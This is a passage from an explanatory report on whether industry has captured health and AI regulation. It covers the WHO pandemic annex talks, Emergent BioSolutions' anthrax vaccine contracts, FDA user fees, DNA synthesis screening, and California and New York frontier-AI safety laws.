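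The table compares some of the changes with what the industry wanted. The earlier proposals come from the WHO's first full draft (February 2023) and from two accounts of the talks, by Greenup and colleagues and by Villarreal (2025), in *Expanding the Core Foundations of Global Health Law through a Pandemic Agreement*.

| Issue | Earlier draft or proposal | Text adopted in 2025 | Industry's position |
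|---|---|---|---|
| Patent waivers | Governments would support temporary waivers in a pandemic | Governments will cooperate, where appropriate, on temporary measures they have agreed elsewhere | No wording that limits intellectual property |
| Know-how | A power to compel companies to share trade secrets across borders | Governments will encourage companies to share | Sharing should be voluntary |
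| Publicly funded research | Governments must publish information about the funding and contracts | The same duty, qualified by phrases such as "in accordance with national law" | Against the transparency provisions |
| Production set aside for the WHO | 20 per cent, half of it donated | 20 per cent, at least half of it donated, from companies that take part | In favour, and cited as the industry's own commitment |

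The positions on patents and know-how come from IFPMA's *Sixth meeting of the open-ended Intergovernmental Working Group (IGWG 6)* (2026), a statement issued ten months after the agreement's adoption. On research funding, Public Citizen reports opposition from the Chamber of Commerce and the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), another trade association. In the first three rows, the text moved towards the industry's positions, but that alone does not prove that companies caused the changes.

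A dispute over sharing know-how nearly prevented the agreement. In April 2025 the European Union, "spurred on by Germany" in 't Hoen's words, wanted to define technology transfer as "voluntary and on mutually agreed terms". Developing countries refused. WTO law already lets governments override a patent holder in some circumstances, and defining all technology transfer as voluntary in the treaty would have made those powers harder to use.

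After a session of more than 24 hours and a three-day break, the negotiators replaced the word "voluntary" with "as mutually agreed". A footnote explains that this means "willingly undertaken" and does not affect rights under other agreements. "Willingly undertaken" means nearly the same as "voluntary", so the companies got most of what they wanted. Developing countries kept their existing powers and won a clause obliging other parties to respect their use of them, which matters because governments that override patents often come under political pressure.

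The drug industry offered the principle of a set-aside in the 2022 Berlin Declaration, in which companies pledged to reserve part of their production for poorer countries. Referring to that pledge, IFPMA told the Assembly in 2026 that its commitments on set-asides "have been reflected in the Pandemic Agreement". But developing countries had to fight for a fixed percentage, which was one of their central demands. A Brazilian vice-chair of the talks called the set-asides "the major battle" in an interview that Villarreal cites.

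Wording can weaken for reasons other than industry influence. The duties to prevent outbreaks, for example by monitoring diseases in animals, also became vaguer from one draft to the next, but the main resistance to them came from developing countries worried about the cost, while wealthy countries wanted firm obligations. When everyone must consent to a text, negotiators tend to drop whatever any large group strongly dislikes.

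### How the pathogen annex would work

The agreement left its hardest part, pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), to an annex. Under PABS, countries share disease samples and genetic data, and companies that use them share vaccines, drugs or money in return. No country can sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex.

Under the draft, if doctors found an unknown virus in a patient, their government would identify it, assess the risk and notify the WHO. It would then share samples and the genetic sequence through approved laboratories and databases, with a permanent identifier attached to each. A company that wanted to take part would sign a contract with the WHO. If the virus caused a pandemic emergency, the company would donate at least 10 per cent of the resulting vaccines, treatments or tests as they were produced. It would reserve roughly another 10 per cent at affordable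 prices, which it would still have to negotiate with the WHO.

By September 2026 negotiators largely agreed on the first few of these steps, but not on whether countries would be legally required to take them, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, a report for the advocacy group Third World Network (Ramakrishnan, 2026). Some governments, most of them wealthy, want countries to report a pathogen within 24 hours of identifying it. Others argue that the risk should be assessed first, because scientists sometimes find new viruses in remote animal populations where they don't yet threaten anyone.

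The main dispute is over when a user must accept obligations. African countries propose a "federated" system, in which countries or regional centres keep control of the data and a manufacturer must sign a contract before seeing it. The EU prefers a "hybrid" system with open databases and several routes to access (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, calls the demand for contracts up front a "transactional approach" that is unlikely to work.

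Genetic data are difficult to control because anyone can copy them. Adam Strobeyko, writing in the same collection as 't Hoen, thinks it is technically infeasible to police billions of sequences on thousands of databases without disrupting research. Strobeyko would instead leave the data open and later check patent applications, clinical trial documents and requests for regulatory approval for their use. A company would owe something once it had a product to sell. This would keep research fast, but countries would have to share first and rely on enforcement afterwards, an arrangement many of them distrust.

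### The industry's case and the reply

IFPMA's *Statement at the fourth meeting of the open-ended Intergovernmental Working Group* (2025) asks negotiators to keep what worked during COVID-19, namely quick access to pathogens and sequences and research that produced vaccines at record speed. It accepts that the products were not distributed equitably and that this needs fixing. But IFPMA objects to fixing it by putting conditions on the data, because scientists who must negotiate before they can study a virus lose time when it matters most. IFPMA says this has begun to happen, and that restrictions on data from the 2026 Ebola outbreak left researchers unsure what they were allowed to do.

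Second, IFPMA warns that compulsory payments would drive companies away and take money from research on vaccines for diseases that may never spread. Few companies develop such vaccines, because they may never find a buyer for them. IFPMA also wants the annex to cover only pandemic emergencies, precisely defined, so that laboratories doing routine work do not take on obligations by accident.

Companies could refuse to sign the contracts, so negotiators have reason to take the warning seriously. What the WHO receives depends on the share of doses that companies set aside and on how many companies sign. With a 20 per cent share and companies making 90 per cent of the world's doses signed up, the WHO would get 18 per cent of all doses. If raising the share to 30 per cent led companies making nearly half of the doses to stay out, it would get about 15 per cent. These participation figures are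 invented, and nobody knows how companies would respond. Negotiators must offer terms that companies will sign, so the industry can influence those terms without lobbying anyone, much as it does in Groll and O'Halloran's model.

Civil society groups reply that goodwill failed last time. In *Concerns Over Bureau's Text on PABS Annex*, an open letter about the January 2026 session, they ask for enforceable contracts for every user, registration of anyone who downloads a sequence, and firm annual payments from users who earn money from the system. The draft they criticise would bind only commercial users. A university could download a sequence without a contract and pass it to a company that also had none, and neither would owe anything. This looks like a real gap, and the groups note that contracts for transferring biological material commonly ban such sharing.

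More than 80 developing countries submitted their own draft contracts in December 2025. They also want manufacturers to pay a subscription, transfer technology and license pandemic products to other makers. Some of their negotiators have directly answered the argument about speed. Pakistan's delegate said that "availability somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). By this argument, countries would share faster if they could see what they would get in return.

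Restricted access to the Ebola data is consistent with both accounts. IFPMA sees it as a warning that a system with many conditions would hinder research. But the annex does not exist yet, so its conditions cannot have caused the restrictions, and a country with no guarantee of vaccines has a motive to withhold its data. IFPMA's statement gives no estimate of any delay. Negotiators have also not agreed how much companies would pay, so nobody can say how much research the payments would deter.

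A delegate told Ramakrishnan that some wealthy countries wanted access to pathogens that could cause an international emergency short of a pandemic, but would not promise products in return during such an emergency. The present Ebola outbreak is an emergency of this kind. If companies' duties began only with a pandemic, as IFPMA's preferred scope suggests, the countries worst hit by an outbreak like this one could share their pathogens without being owed any products in return.

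### Who gets into the talks

Only governments negotiate, and they do so behind closed doors (Patnaik, 2026, *Global Health Negotiations Proceed in the Backdrop of Elections at the WHO*). IFPMA and civil society groups can make statements at the meetings. IFPMA prepared statements for at least five sessions between November 2025 and July 2026. In the earliest, *Statement on PABS Instrument at the third meeting* (2025), it asked negotiators not to reopen principles already agreed.

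The civil society groups complain that their access has been nearly worthless. In January 2026 the officials running the talks did not publish their proposed text, and they let the groups speak only on the last day, after governments had begun discussing it. The groups had to piece the text together from copies they collected informally. They do not claim in their letter that companies saw the text earlier. Any advantage the industry has probably comes from contact with governments at home. No equivalent of the US lobbying filings covers private meetings with delegations in Geneva.

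### Industry influence or national interest?

A government may defend its drug companies because they lobbied it, or because it wants the jobs, tax revenue and early access to vaccines that they bring. Germany is home to Bayer and to BioNTech, which developed a COVID-19 vaccine with Pfizer. Even without lobbying, it would have had reasons to resist compulsory sharing of know-how. EU officials also have a public health argument for open data, and Strobeyko, who has no drugs to sell, shares their doubts about controlling databases.

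Supporters of a waiver have commercial interests too. India makes a large share of the world's generic medicines and vaccines, and its manufacturers would have gained business from a waiver and would gain from compulsory licences. India's case for fairer access and Germany's position are not wrong just because Indian manufacturers and Bayer have a commercial interest in them.

The American change of course in 2021 is the best evidence that a government hosting large drug companies can reject what they ask for. The US changed its position while the industry was lobbying hard, after a new administration had been elected. The evidence that such governments follow the industry is mostly that the two hold similar views. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that almost every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the talks in September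 2026 wanted standard contracts with manufacturers, and that the EU opposed them. IFPMA also objects to making access depend on contracts.

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires showing that officials in Berlin or Brussels would have taken a different position without the companies' efforts. The public record shows only that the industry had a clear aim and that the rules on know-how ended up close to it.

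### What the US withdrawal changed

The US Chamber of Commerce had 49 people lobbying the US government on the Pandemic Agreement in 2024, and BIO had 16 in the second quarter of that year, according to Public Citizen. In public comments, both criticised the agreement's provisions on intellectual property. The second Trump administration then announced that it would leave the WHO, and from February 2025 the negotiators met without the United States.

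Governments agreed the text two months later. Some observers thought the American absence had made the remaining delegations more constructive, although cuts to global health funding had also made them anxious to show they could still agree on something. Opposition to compulsory sharing continued without the United States, and the EU took it up in April, so resistance to stronger rules evidently did not depend on lobbying in Washington.

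The US withdrawal may matter more once the system is running. Villarreal notes that US companies developed up to two-thirds of new vaccines in recent decades. These companies could still sign contracts with the WHO, but the agreement would not oblige their government to encourage them to do so. If companies making two-thirds of the world's doses stayed out and all others signed, a 20 per cent set-aside would yield less than 7 per cent of all doses.

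### Where the talks stand at the end of 2026

Governments missed their first deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex, in May 2026, and a ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text. The new target is the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). International Health Policies' *IHP News 907* (2026) lists further informal talks in December and formal sessions in January, February and March.

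The same Assembly will choose the WHO's next director-general. Seven people are running, and IFPMA's director general wrote to them publicly in November (Reddy 2026, *Open letter to the candidates for the post of WHO Director-General*).

Companies face no new obligations while the deadlock lasts, but they also lack the assured access to pathogens that they want. Zampetti complains that the annex is holding the whole agreement "hostage", and IFPMA worries that the dispute will undo the set-aside already agreed. Even if the Assembly adopts the annex in May, the agreement will not take effect until 60 countries ratify it, which could take years.

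## Have health companies captured the agencies that prepare for outbreaks?

The strongest evidence of capture among US agencies that prepare for outbreaks comes from the national emergency medical reserve, which for years spent much of its budget on one company's anthrax vaccine. The evidence that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been captured is weaker, because faster drug approval has helped patients as well as companies. At least one large company in the synthetic DNA market has asked the government for binding rules.

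### The anthrax vaccine and the national stockpile

The Strategic National Stockpile holds drugs, vaccines and equipment for states and cities to use in a health emergency. Congress first funded it in 1998. That year, the company now called Emergent BioSolutions paid the state of Michigan $25 million for an ageing factory and the licence for the country's only approved anthrax vaccine, BioThrax. After anthrax letters sent to politicians and journalists killed five people in 2001, the government began to buy the vaccine for civilians.

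The New York Times' *How Emergent BioSolutions Put an ‘Extraordinary Burden’ on the U.S.’s Troubled Stockpile* (2021), based on 40,000 pages of documents and more than 60 interviews, found that from 2010 to 2018 Emergent's anthrax vaccine took up more than 40 per cent of the stockpile's budget, which averaged $560 million a year. Emergent charged about $3.35 a dose in 1998 and about $30 by 2021, nearly a sixfold rise after inflation. Its gross profit margin on the vaccine was about 75 per cent.

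The government's target of 75 million doses began as a guess. Kenneth Bernard, a biodefence adviser to President George W. Bush, recalled a meeting after the 2001 attacks at which somebody said he couldn't imagine an attack on more than three cities at once. Three large cities have about 25 million people, and each person needed three doses. Bernard said officials had meant to revisit the number.

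Anthrax does not spread from person to person, and cheap antibiotics are the main defence. In 2007 a government contractor estimated that prompt antibiotics would reduce serious illness after a large outdoor attack by more than 80 per cent, and that adding the vaccine would reduce it by only another 4 per cent. Emergent replied that the study did not reflect all the research.

### How Emergent protected its orders

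In 2013 a team of health and homeland security officials concluded that the country could hold less BioThrax and still be ready for a range of plausible attacks. Two years later the stockpile's managers recommended buying less and spending the savings on other needs.

Emergent spent more than $4 million on lobbying in 2015, up from an average of about $3 million a year. That average roughly matched the spending of AstraZeneca and Bristol Myers Squibb, which had at least 17 times Emergent's revenue. Emergent also hired half a dozen lobbyists from a firm led by a former chief of staff to Lamar Alexander, the Republican senator who chaired the health committee. Three former congressmen had also lobbied for the company. A Senate panel then encouraged the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which ran the stockpile, to consider keeping its planned purchases, and the government bought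 $300 million worth of the vaccine.

The CDC tried again in June 2016, announcing that it would buy about six million doses a year under Emergent's next contract, down from nine million. Weeks earlier, Emergent's lobbyists had approached Roy Blunt, the senator whose subcommittee controlled the stockpile's budget. According to a lobbyist's email, Blunt asked for a one-page summary of the company's complaint to take on a visit to the CDC. His spokeswoman said he did not intervene on Emergent's behalf. Company executives told health officials that Emergent might have to close factories and stop supplying some products. The government moved another $100 million to the vaccine from an agency that develops new medical products for emergencies. A year later, Emergent paid about $200 million in cash for two more products that the stockpile was already buying.

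In 2016, Emergent's vice president for investor relations said, "I don't have a marketing expense. I have lobbying expense." The company had good reason to spend so much. At $30 a dose, losing three million doses a year would have cost it $90 million in sales and, at its usual margin, about $68 million in gross profit. Spending $4 million on lobbying would have paid for itself if it made avoiding one year's cut six percentage points more likely.

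The government did not fund a 2015 plan to buy tens of millions of N95 respirator masks, and when COVID-19 arrived, the stockpile had 12 million. If a mask costs a dollar, the extra $100 million for Emergent would have bought 100 million masks, more than eight times what the stockpile had. But money saved on anthrax might have gone to something else, and the White House budget office later refused a request for extra money for masks.

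### The official who had worked for the company

Robert Kadlec took charge of emergency preparedness at the US health department in 2017, and the stockpile moved from the CDC to his office the next year. He had been a consultant to Emergent, and told the Times that the company had paid him several thousand dollars a month in 2013 and 2014. Contracts described in the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021) show a larger sum, $120,000 a year for three years from February 2012.

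In July 2019 the government agreed to buy millions of doses of Emergent's new anthrax vaccine, which the FDA had not yet approved, and stopped funding its competitors. Kadlec said the final decision was his. He explained that Emergent was further ahead, and that a vaccine needing two doses instead of three would free money for other things. He also complained that anthrax spending had kept him from buying more masks and ventilators.

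This is a serious conflict of interest, but it only partly explains what happened. Kadlec had long worried about bioterrorism, and Emergent had already won its biggest fights under President Obama, even though his officials wanted to buy less.

### Does the anthrax case pass the capture test?

Carpenter and Moss wrote their test for regulation, but it applies equally well to government purchases. The stockpile managers' recommendation serves as the test's account of the public interest. The government twice backed away from cuts its experts supported, and emails and witnesses link the company's efforts to the second reversal.

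The evidence for capture is weakest on whether lobbying caused the government's anthrax purchases. Many members of Congress already feared anthrax without being lobbied. Nicole Lurie, who led the purchasing group under Obama, said Republicans were ready to accuse the administration of being soft on terrorism. The government also depended on a single supplier. Richard Hatchett, another health official involved, said that with one seller and one buyer, "the customer needs the partner to survive."

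Emergent's lobbying may have helped create that dependence. Its early rival, VaxGen, had a government contract to make a more modern vaccine but lost it in 2006. CIDRAP's *Newspaper says lobbying helped sink anthrax vaccine* summarises an investigation which found that Emergent's campaign damaged VaxGen's credibility in Congress and the Bush administration. However, auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that VaxGen had accepted an aggressive timetable without enough technical expertise or other sources of money. The FDA's requirements for emergency use were also unclear when VaxGen signed the contract. VaxGen might well have failed even without the lobbying.

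Emergent calls its lobbying "education-focused" and says it invested in protection against anthrax when almost no one else would. Some vaccine is clearly worth having. CIDRAP's *Cyfendus for postexposure prophylaxis after inhalation anthrax exposures in Wyoming* reports that doctors used the company's newer vaccine after people there were exposed to anthrax. The evidence therefore fits weak capture, in which the public still benefits from a programme but less than it should. Much of that evidence comes from officials who lost the argument, though the budget figures and the lobbyist's email do not depend on their memories.

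### The ruined COVID-19 vaccines

In May 2020 the government gave Emergent a $628 million contract, most of it to reserve factory space for COVID-19 vaccines. The government paid $27 million a month in reservation fees, whether or not the factories made anything. Emergent's Baltimore plant was to make both the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines, although it had never won approval to mass-produce any product, the NZ Herald reported.

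Inspectors had found serious problems before the award, including poorly trained staff and weak protection against contamination. In March 2021 tests showed that material from the AstraZeneca vaccine had contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's. The total losses were much larger than the 15 million doses first reported. Congressional Democrats' staff set them out in the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022):

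| Reason for the loss | Doses |
|---|---|
| Poor quality control, late 2020 and early 2021 | 240 million |
| Expiry in quarantine after production stopped | 60 million |
| Quality problems after production resumed in July 2021 | 90 million |

Three months later the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022) raised the count by 135 million doses, to 525 million. The count is of doses that could have been made from the key ingredient Emergent discarded, not of finished vials, as Bruggeman and Pezenik (2022) explain in *Emergent BioSolutions discarded ingredients for 400 million COVID-19 vaccines, probe finds*. The FDA did release more than 180 million doses made at the plant.

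The investigators also found that employees had removed quality warning tags from containers just before an FDA visit in February 2021. A consultant wrote that they did this "to avoid drawing attention". A company spokesman said Emergent had been "forthcoming with the FDA", according to KFF Health News' *Emergent factory hid vaccine troubles from FDA, congressional report finds*.

This does not prove that Emergent's influence won it the contract. Officials were desperate for factory space in the spring of 2020, and one described the government's purchases then as "panic buying". The FDA told Emergent in June 2020 that the plant was not ready for commercial production, and had it stop making new material in April 2021. The health department cancelled the contract that November, after paying $330 million. Emergent committed misconduct by hiding evidence from inspectors, but it would not have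 needed to hide anything if it had captured them.

### What has happened to the contracts since

Emergent kept its anthrax business after losing the COVID-19 work. In autumn 2021 the government awarded the company nearly $400 million for anthrax vaccine over 18 months, according to Endpoints News' *Emergent lands another big money contract from BARDA for anthrax*. The White House had announced an audit of the stockpile that March, as Becker's Hospital Review's *US to audit Strategic National Stockpile after New York Times investigation* reported.

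The government spent more than $370 million on Emergent BioSolutions' anthrax vaccines in 2020, but later orders were much smaller. The FDA approved the two-dose vaccine, now called Cyfendus, in July 2023, and the government ordered another $75 million worth that November, according to Fierce Pharma. Emergent announced a $30 million order in September 2025. The latest order, in August 2026, was worth $24 million, according to the company's *Form 8-K* (2026), which also mentions a military order for BioThrax worth up to $21.5 million.

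Emergent still sells the government other products. In March 2026 it won a contract of about $54 million for a smallpox-related treatment (Baker, 2026, *Emergent BioSolutions Gets $60m in Smallpox Contracts*). Its total revenue in 2025 was $743 million (Emergent BioSolutions, 2026), about half the 2020 figure. Any hold Emergent had over anthrax purchases has weakened. The pandemic changed Congress's position on anthrax spending. Alexander, by then retired from the Senate, said in 2021 that Congress would no longer let anthrax take half the budget.

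### Who pays for drug review?

The FDA decides which medicines and vaccines companies may sell in the United States, and fees from companies cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of its prescription drug review programme. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, a company now pays more than $4 million to apply for approval of a new drug if the application includes clinical data. In return, the FDA promises to complete most reviews by a deadline, normally within ten months of an initial paperwork check for a standard application and within six months for a priority one.

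The drug industry has more influence over the terms of FDA review than over whether a particular drug is approved, since a company pays the same fee either way. The fee law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates deadlines, staffing and review methods with trade associations, including PhRMA. The FDA must publish minutes of these negotiations and consult patient and consumer groups, but it meets those groups separately. The agreed terms then go to Congress. If the current law lapsed in September 2027, the FDA would lose the money that pays many of its reviewers, so it is hard for the agency or Congress to reject terms that the industry has accepted.

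### Do deadlines make drugs less safe?

Daniel Carpenter, the co-author of the capture test, also produced some of the best evidence that the deadlines cause harm. In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. Drugs approved just before a deadline had about five times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and about four times the odds of receiving a new "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious. The withdrawal estimate is very uncertain because few drugs are ever withdrawn, and FDA staff disputed some of the data. In a 2012 study, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

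Slow reviews also kill people by delaying drugs that work. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster reviews under the fee law had saved up to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had cost at most 56,000 years of life, less than half their lowest estimate of the gain. The loss figure leaves out drugs that caused harm but stayed on sale. Still, patients seem to have gained a lot from the deadlines, and critics who say the deadlines betray the public interest have to explain that gain.

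### Do reviewers favour future employers?

Many FDA reviewers go on to work for drug companies. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad (2016), in the *BMJ*, followed 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 went to work or consult for the industry. In a 2018 investigation for *Science*, the journalist Charles Piller found that 11 of 16 medical examiners who had left for new jobs were working for or advising companies they had recently regulated.

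These numbers show that the incentive exists, but neither study tested whether reviewers were more lenient with future employers. Cancer drug specialists have few other places to work, and a company may value a demanding reviewer who knows how to get a good application through. A better test would compare decisions on similar drugs by reviewers who later left for industry and by colleagues who stayed.

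Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) argues instead that the FDA's authority depends on the respect of doctors, scientists, patients and politicians, which a harmful drug can damage for decades. Officials therefore have a strong reason to resist companies. They also have a reason to move quickly when organised patients demand a treatment, as AIDS activists did in the 1980s. A quick decision can then look like a favour to industry when it is mainly a response to patients.

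The FDA's handling of COVID-19 vaccines fits this account well. In October 2020, while the White House was pressing for speed before an election, the agency asked manufacturers for safety data covering a median of two months after the final dose. Nine companies had already pledged not to seek approval until their large trials supported it. They wanted the agency's reputation intact because they needed the public to trust the vaccines.

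The case against the FDA does not establish capture. Industry certainly influences the agency's review deadlines, and some drugs have probably reached patients too soon as a result, but there is no good evidence that the fee system as a whole has moved policy away from the public interest.

### Companies that asked for rules on synthetic DNA

Companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send them, and a skilled person could use that DNA to rebuild a dangerous virus. Sellers can guard against this by comparing each order with the sequences of known pathogens and checking the customer's identity. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, have agreed to do both. This voluntary screening has large gaps. When Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped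 them.

Screening takes staff and time, and a seller that does it thoroughly can lose customers to one that doesn't. Twist Bioscience, a large DNA maker, has called for mandatory screening. A mandate would stop careless sellers from undercutting careful ones, so the company's interest and the public's largely coincide here. A costly rule might also burden smaller competitors, which Stigler would suspect a company like Twist of wanting.

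In 2024 the Biden administration decided that researchers with federal funding should buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. Privately funded buyers could still have used other suppliers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new one. A 2023 bill to require sellers to screen orders had also failed. The lack of a screening requirement looks more like neglect than capture, since one of the industry's leading companies is asking for one.

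### Scientists and risky pathogen research

Universities and scientists, more than companies, have resisted tighter control of research that could make pathogens more dangerous. In 2023 journals of the American Society for Microbiology published a commentary by more than 150 virologists, who warned that excessive restrictions would hinder work on vaccines and leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Critics answer that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic, and scientists should not be the main judges of their own experiments.

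The critics have a point about how oversight is structured. The National Institutes of Health pays for much of this research, and under a policy adopted in 2017 it also decided which proposals to send for special review. It sent only a handful in the first few years. Scientists run the agency, advise it and receive its funding, which makes it a likely place for cultural capture. That could explain the small number of referrals, but it could also be that few proposals were dangerous enough to qualify, and no one has shown which explanation is right.

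Researchers' influence did not prevent a funding pause in 2025. On 5 May, the day before a broader policy from the Biden administration was due to take effect, Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. The order gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy. They missed the deadline, which left laboratories unsure what the pause covered.

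## How have technology companies shaped AI law in the United States?

Technology companies have helped defeat one state bill on AI safety and soften two others that became law. Most of them want a federal law that overrides state AI laws, but they have not yet obtained one. Congress had passed no general law on AI safety by December 2026, so the main binding rules written for frontier AI in the United States come from California and New York.

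### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, a level that few if any models had then reached. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The bill would have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage.

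Google, Meta, OpenAI and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator opposed the bill. Meta, which lets anyone download some of its models, argued that making developers liable for other people's misuse would discourage such releases. OpenAI wrote to Wiener in August that Congress should set rules of this kind, and he replied that Congress had not done so. AI safety groups sponsored the bill, and Elon Musk, who ran the AI company xAI, backed it.

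In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if legislators made the changes it listed. In August, Wiener announced amendments and credited Anthropic with some of them.

| Provision | Before the August amendments | After | Published request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties before any harm | The attorney general could seek them for breaches of the rules | Only after harm, or if there was an imminent threat to public safety | Anthropic wanted early enforcement limited to missing or false safety plans and imminent catastrophes |
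| New regulator | A Frontier Model Division | No division; an existing state agency and a small board would do some of its work | Anthropic asked the state to drop the division |
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm | "Reasonable care", with the safety plan's quality as one factor | Anthropic proposed that courts consider the plan's quality |
| False statements to the state | Perjury, a crime | Civil penalties | Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator objected that developers might go to prison |
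| Identity checks on customers renting very large amounts of computing power | Required | Still required | Anthropic asked the state to drop them |

Such direct evidence that a company changed a bill is rare. The letter came before the amendments, several of them match it, and the sponsor said they came from Anthropic. It is less clear whether the changes harmed the public. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew enough about AI safety to write detailed rules, and that companies would take more care if they expected to be held liable for a disaster. The liability argument is weakest for the worst disasters. A developer worth $10 billion cannot pay for more than $10 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit does no more to deter a $1 trillion disaster than a $10 billion one.

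Even after the amendments, Anthropic did not fully endorse the bill. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that the company wasn't certain. The legislature passed the bill, eight California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto it, and he did so on 29 September 2024.

Newsom objected that the bill applied only to the largest models and could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That is an argument for a broader law, which the companies certainly did not want. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that their warnings about driving AI businesses out of California influenced him more than he admitted in his veto message. But leading members of his own party, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill, and the public record doesn't show how much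 each group influenced him.

### What California passed instead

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had criticised SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, and Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, around that idea. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

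SB 53 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report safety concerns, but it does not make developers liable for catastrophes or require them to be able to shut a model down. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than Meta's revenue for three minutes.

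Legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits from the bill shortly before the final votes. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they followed certain federal or European ones. Under the final law, the state may let companies follow an equivalent federal rule for reporting incidents, which is a small part of what OpenAI requested. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, while several trade associations still opposed it.

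Most of the weakening had happened before the companies began to lobby on SB 53. Wiener needed Newsom's signature and already knew what Newsom would reject. In Groll and O'Halloran's model, an agency that expects a fight proposes a weaker rule. A legislator who expects a veto has the same reason to propose a weaker bill. The industry's victory in 2024 therefore probably influenced the 2025 law too, though the academics' report gave Wiener a separate reason to choose disclosure.

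### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. State senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored it. When Bores later ran for Congress, an AI industry super PAC spent heavily on the race. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models.

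A partner at Andreessen Horowitz called New York's AI bill "stupid, stupid". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained on X that large fines for minor violations could threaten smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to decide whether to sign the bill, and companies used the time to press for a veto or major changes. She first proposed replacing most of the text with that of California's law.

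In New York, a governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it afterwards, and Hochul did so in December 2025. The agreed changes removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, and the law now applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as in California. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The sponsors kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's, and gained a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The law takes effect in January 2027.

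The industry got a weaker law, but Hochul did not veto the bill. She also had a reason of her own to copy California, since a company that must file similar documents in two states can comply more cheaply if the rules match. That explains the revenue threshold and the disclosure rules fairly well, but not why New York had to give up its release ban, because a company could obey both that ban and California's law.

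### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

Technology companies that could not stop every state AI bill asked Congress to restrict state regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In June the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to adopt the ban. Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times, calling it "far too blunt an instrument".

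Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the proposed ban on state AI laws so that states with such laws would lose access to a $500 million fund. Governors and state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did child safety groups. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a state whose musicians want protection from AI imitations, negotiated a five-year version with exemptions and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

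The companies were less isolated than the vote suggests. Even Cruz voted to remove the ban, because the compromise had collapsed and he had nothing to gain by voting with the losing side. Still, the ban failed in a Republican Senate although the House had passed it and some of the world's richest companies wanted it. Its defeat is a clear example of the pattern Hojnacki and colleagues describe, in which business does much worse once opponents notice an issue and organise.

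Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass preemption, by attaching it to the annual defence bill, and failed again. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump then created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list those it considered burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband grants. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order's purpose as protecting innovation from "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime". But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January.

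### What preemption now costs the companies

In 2025 companies asked Congress to override state AI laws without replacing them. The main 2026 proposals would give companies national rules in exchange for new federal duties.

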